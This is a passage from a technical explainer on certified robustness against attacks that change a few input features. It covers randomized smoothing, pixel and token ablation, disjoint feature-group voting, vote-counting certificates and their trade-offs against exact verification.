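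Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use separate probabilities for flipping a 0 and flipping a 1. Suppose the noise adds each missing edge with probability 0.001 and deletes each existing edge with probability 0.6. It then adds about three random edges per node instead of 28. If an attacker adds one edge, the share of copies without that edge falls from 0.999 to 0.6. In the worst case, the winning label gets all its votes from those copies, so its share falls from p to about 0.6p, which is still a majority if p is above 0.833. For one deleted edge, a similar calculation gives a threshold of 0.70.

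Their certificate is also quick to compute. Coordinates that the attacker leaves alone have the same noise before and after the attack, so only the changed coordinates matter. For r changes, the calculation distinguishes r + 1 cases, whatever the size of the input. In Lee and colleagues' calculation, the number of cases can grow with the square of the input size. Their calculation took about four days for each radius and noise level on ImageNet, although the results then apply to any network and any image of that size.

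Tabular records often mix categories with continuous measurements. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) develops a form of smoothing for such inputs.

### One voter for each group of features

The votes can also come from networks that share no inputs. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) divide the features into T separate groups and train one model on each, so a changed feature affects at most one vote.

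On CIFAR-10, the classifier splits the 1,024 pixels among 115 networks, so each network receives only eight or nine. Suppose 70 networks vote "cat", 30 vote "dog" and the other 15 vote for other labels. Changing one pixel can at worst switch one vote from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead of 40 by two. After 19 such changes, "cat" still leads 51 to 49. A twentieth can produce a tie, which goes to whichever label comes first in a fixed list, so the certificate covers 20 changes if "cat" comes first and 19 if "dog" does. In general, it covers half the lead, rounded down, after subtracting one vote from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie.

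This count doesn't use the 15 votes for other labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd use them by adding a run-off, in which every network votes for one of the two leading labels. The certificate then has to cover attacks on both rounds, including those that push the winner out of the top two in the first round. The run-off raised the median certificate from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

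The next table compares their method with ablation, using Jia and colleagues' certificate for ablation. Weather and Ames are tabular datasets. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 3 °C of the true temperature for Weather, or within 15% of the true house price for Ames.

| Dataset | Disjoint groups: median certificate (accuracy) | Ablation: median certificate (accuracy) | Time per input, disjoint groups | Time per input, ablation |
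|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels (62.4%) | 10 pixels (64.7%) | 0.007 s | 5.4 s |
| MNIST | 12 pixels (87.2%) | 10 pixels (93.1%) | 0.003 s | 0.68 s |
| Weather | 4 features (76.1%) | 1 feature (75.2%) | 0.0001 s | 0.31 s |
| Ames | 3 features (65.5%) | 1 feature (67.2%) | 0.0004 s | 0.38 s |

With fewer groups, each model uses more features and accuracy rises. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method was more accurate than ablation on all four datasets at the same median certificate, reaching 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and 96.1% on MNIST.

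This advantage probably comes from better individual voters, since the way the votes add up doesn't explain it. If each vote depends on nine pixels, ten changes affect at most 8.5% of ablated copies and 8.7% of 115 disjoint voters. Each disjoint voter trains on a single fixed set of evenly spaced pixels, whereas one ablation network has to work with every random set. Spacing the pixels evenly instead of grouping them at random raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On the tabular data, the disjoint voters were ensembles of decision trees and the ablation models were linear, but disjoint groups still did better when their voters were linear too.

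The same certificate covers attacks on the training data. Each model trains only on its own features, so an attacker who controls one feature in every training record and in the test input still affects only one vote. An attacker could gain this control by compromising one sensor, if each feature comes from a different sensor.

It also covers patches of any shape. On CIFAR-10, with 180 voters, Hammoudeh and Lowd certify 41.0% of images against changes to any 25 pixels. They report 30.3% for the bound-propagation method of Chiang and colleagues, which covers only 5 × 5 squares. Newer patch defences certify nearly 60% against such squares, but their results depend on the patch's shape. One certifies between 0% and 72.7% of images against 24-pixel rectangles, depending on their proportions.

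### Ablating words

The ablation certificate carries over directly to text if each word or token counts as one coordinate. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies it to language models. If the model receives k randomly chosen tokens out of N and an attacker replaces R of the N, its certificate requires the winner's lead to exceed approximately 2 − 2(1 − R/N)ᵏ.

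This approximation slightly understates the required lead. With 200 tokens, 20 kept and 5 replaced, it gives 0.79, while the exact formula gives 0.83. A rigorous certificate should use the exact formula, especially for short texts.

The paper also concludes that language models without ablation have zero certified robustness against replaced tokens. If the model sees every token, any replacement affects every vote, so this certificate guarantees nothing. But the model might still be robust, and another method might be able to prove it.

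*AdaptDel* (2025) smooths by deleting parts of the input text instead of replacing tokens, and the deletion rate can vary.

A vote doesn't provide a certificate by itself. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority vote of several models is robust if most of the models are robust on that input and agree on the label, so we would have to certify those models first. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, no voter has to be robust, because the proof relies only on the voters sharing no features.

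### Why counting votes avoids the hardness

Computing k* is NP-hard for arbitrary networks, and so is approximating it, but voting certificates take almost no computation beyond the votes themselves. This is consistent with the hardness results because the certificate is only a lower bound on k*, with no guaranteed approximation ratio. For example, no change can flip the decision of a classifier that gives every image the same label, but ablation that keeps 45 pixels of an MNIST digit certifies only 11 changes.

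The certificate also becomes trivial as the new classifier approaches an ordinary network. If ablation keeps all the pixels, or if there is only one voter and it sees all the features, the vote is the original network's decision. Computing k* is then as hard as it is for the original network, and the certificate proves only that k* is at least 1.

Counting is easy when the groups are disjoint, because affecting r voters takes at least r changes. If the groups overlap, one change can affect several voters, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that finding the best certificate becomes NP-hard. An example based on Vertex Cover shows why. Each of a graph's m edges has a voter that reads the inputs for the edge's two ends and votes A only if both are 0. Another m − 1 voters always vote A, and every input starts at 0. The decision flips only if all m edge voters switch to B, so the attacker has to change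 the inputs of a vertex cover.

Ablated copies overlap too, but every set of s pixels is equally likely. Any r changed pixels therefore affect the same fraction of copies, so we don't need to search for the worst choice.

### Keeping the network or replacing it

A voting certificate applies only to the vote. *Position* (2025) says that smoothing reinterprets the model as a smoothed classifier and then certifies that classifier. If a company certifies the vote but deploys the base network on whole images to save time, it has no guarantee for the network it deploys.

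Voting also adds computation to every prediction, not just to certification. A verified network still runs once per image, while ablation needs thousands of runs and disjoint groups need one run of each voter, though the voters can be small. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with the settings in the table, training the disjoint voters on one machine took about ten times as long as training the ablation network.

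Accuracy usually falls as well. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Levine and Feizi's ordinary reference networks had accuracies of 93.0% and 76.2%, while their ablation classifiers with the largest median certificates reached at most 78.3% and 61.0%. The base network has to work well on damaged inputs, which usually requires special training. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) likewise found that, with L2 smoothing, the language models it tested gave no consistently useful certified accuracy without training on noisy data.

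Ablation adds a small chance of error. An MNIST digit has more than 10⁷³ sets of 45 pixels, so we can only estimate the vote shares from a sample. In the CIFAR-10 example, certifying five changes required a share of 81.7%. If 8,300 of 10,000 copies vote for a label, we can be 95% confident that its true share is above 82.3%, and the certificate holds with that confidence. If 8,200 do, the lower limit is about 81.3%, so certification fails even though the estimate of 82% is high enough. Larger samples allow much higher confidence. Jia and colleagues use 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, and Levine and Feizi found that these settings left their median certificates on MNIST and ImageNet unchanged. The predicted label also comes from a sample, and their classifier returns no label if the vote is too close. Disjoint groups avoid sampling error because we can count every vote.

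*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes training a fast proxy to imitate a certificate that is slow to compute. This method limits the risk of false approval on average over all inputs, so it doesn't give a separate guarantee for each image.

The main argument for replacing the network is that the original may not be robust enough to certify. On the fully connected MNIST network 6×200 PGD, even a perfect verifier could certify at most 59 of 99 images against six changes, because the other 40 have known adversarial examples. Levine and Feizi's MNIST classifier certifies more than half of all test images against eight changes. Voting also works for large networks, because the proof doesn't depend on their internal structure. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* concludes that smoothing has so far scaled to larger datasets and models than verification, with better certified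 accuracy.

Certifying the existing network preserves its accuracy and can give an exact answer. An auditor assessing a deployed system can't replace it, and its owner may not accept losing 15 percentage points of accuracy. A complete verifier can also find k* exactly and produce an adversarial example when the network isn't robust, whereas a failed voting certificate doesn't show whether the classifier is robust. Verification time may be acceptable for small networks. The images that Deng and colleagues verified at a budget of five pixels took an average of 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones.

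The two approaches can also be combined. Suppose nine models with no features in common vote on a loan, and seven vote to approve it. The lead of five certifies two changes, so k* is at least 3. This bound assumes the worst case, where changing one feature is enough to switch any voter. If a verifier shows that switching the seven approving voters takes 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 changes, the fewest changes that switch three of them is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Because the voters share no features, k* is exactly 5, and we can find it by sorting, as for a linear classifier. Each verification problem is also small. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's Weather experiment, each of the 21 voters uses only six or seven features, so there are at most 128 sets of features to check per voter.
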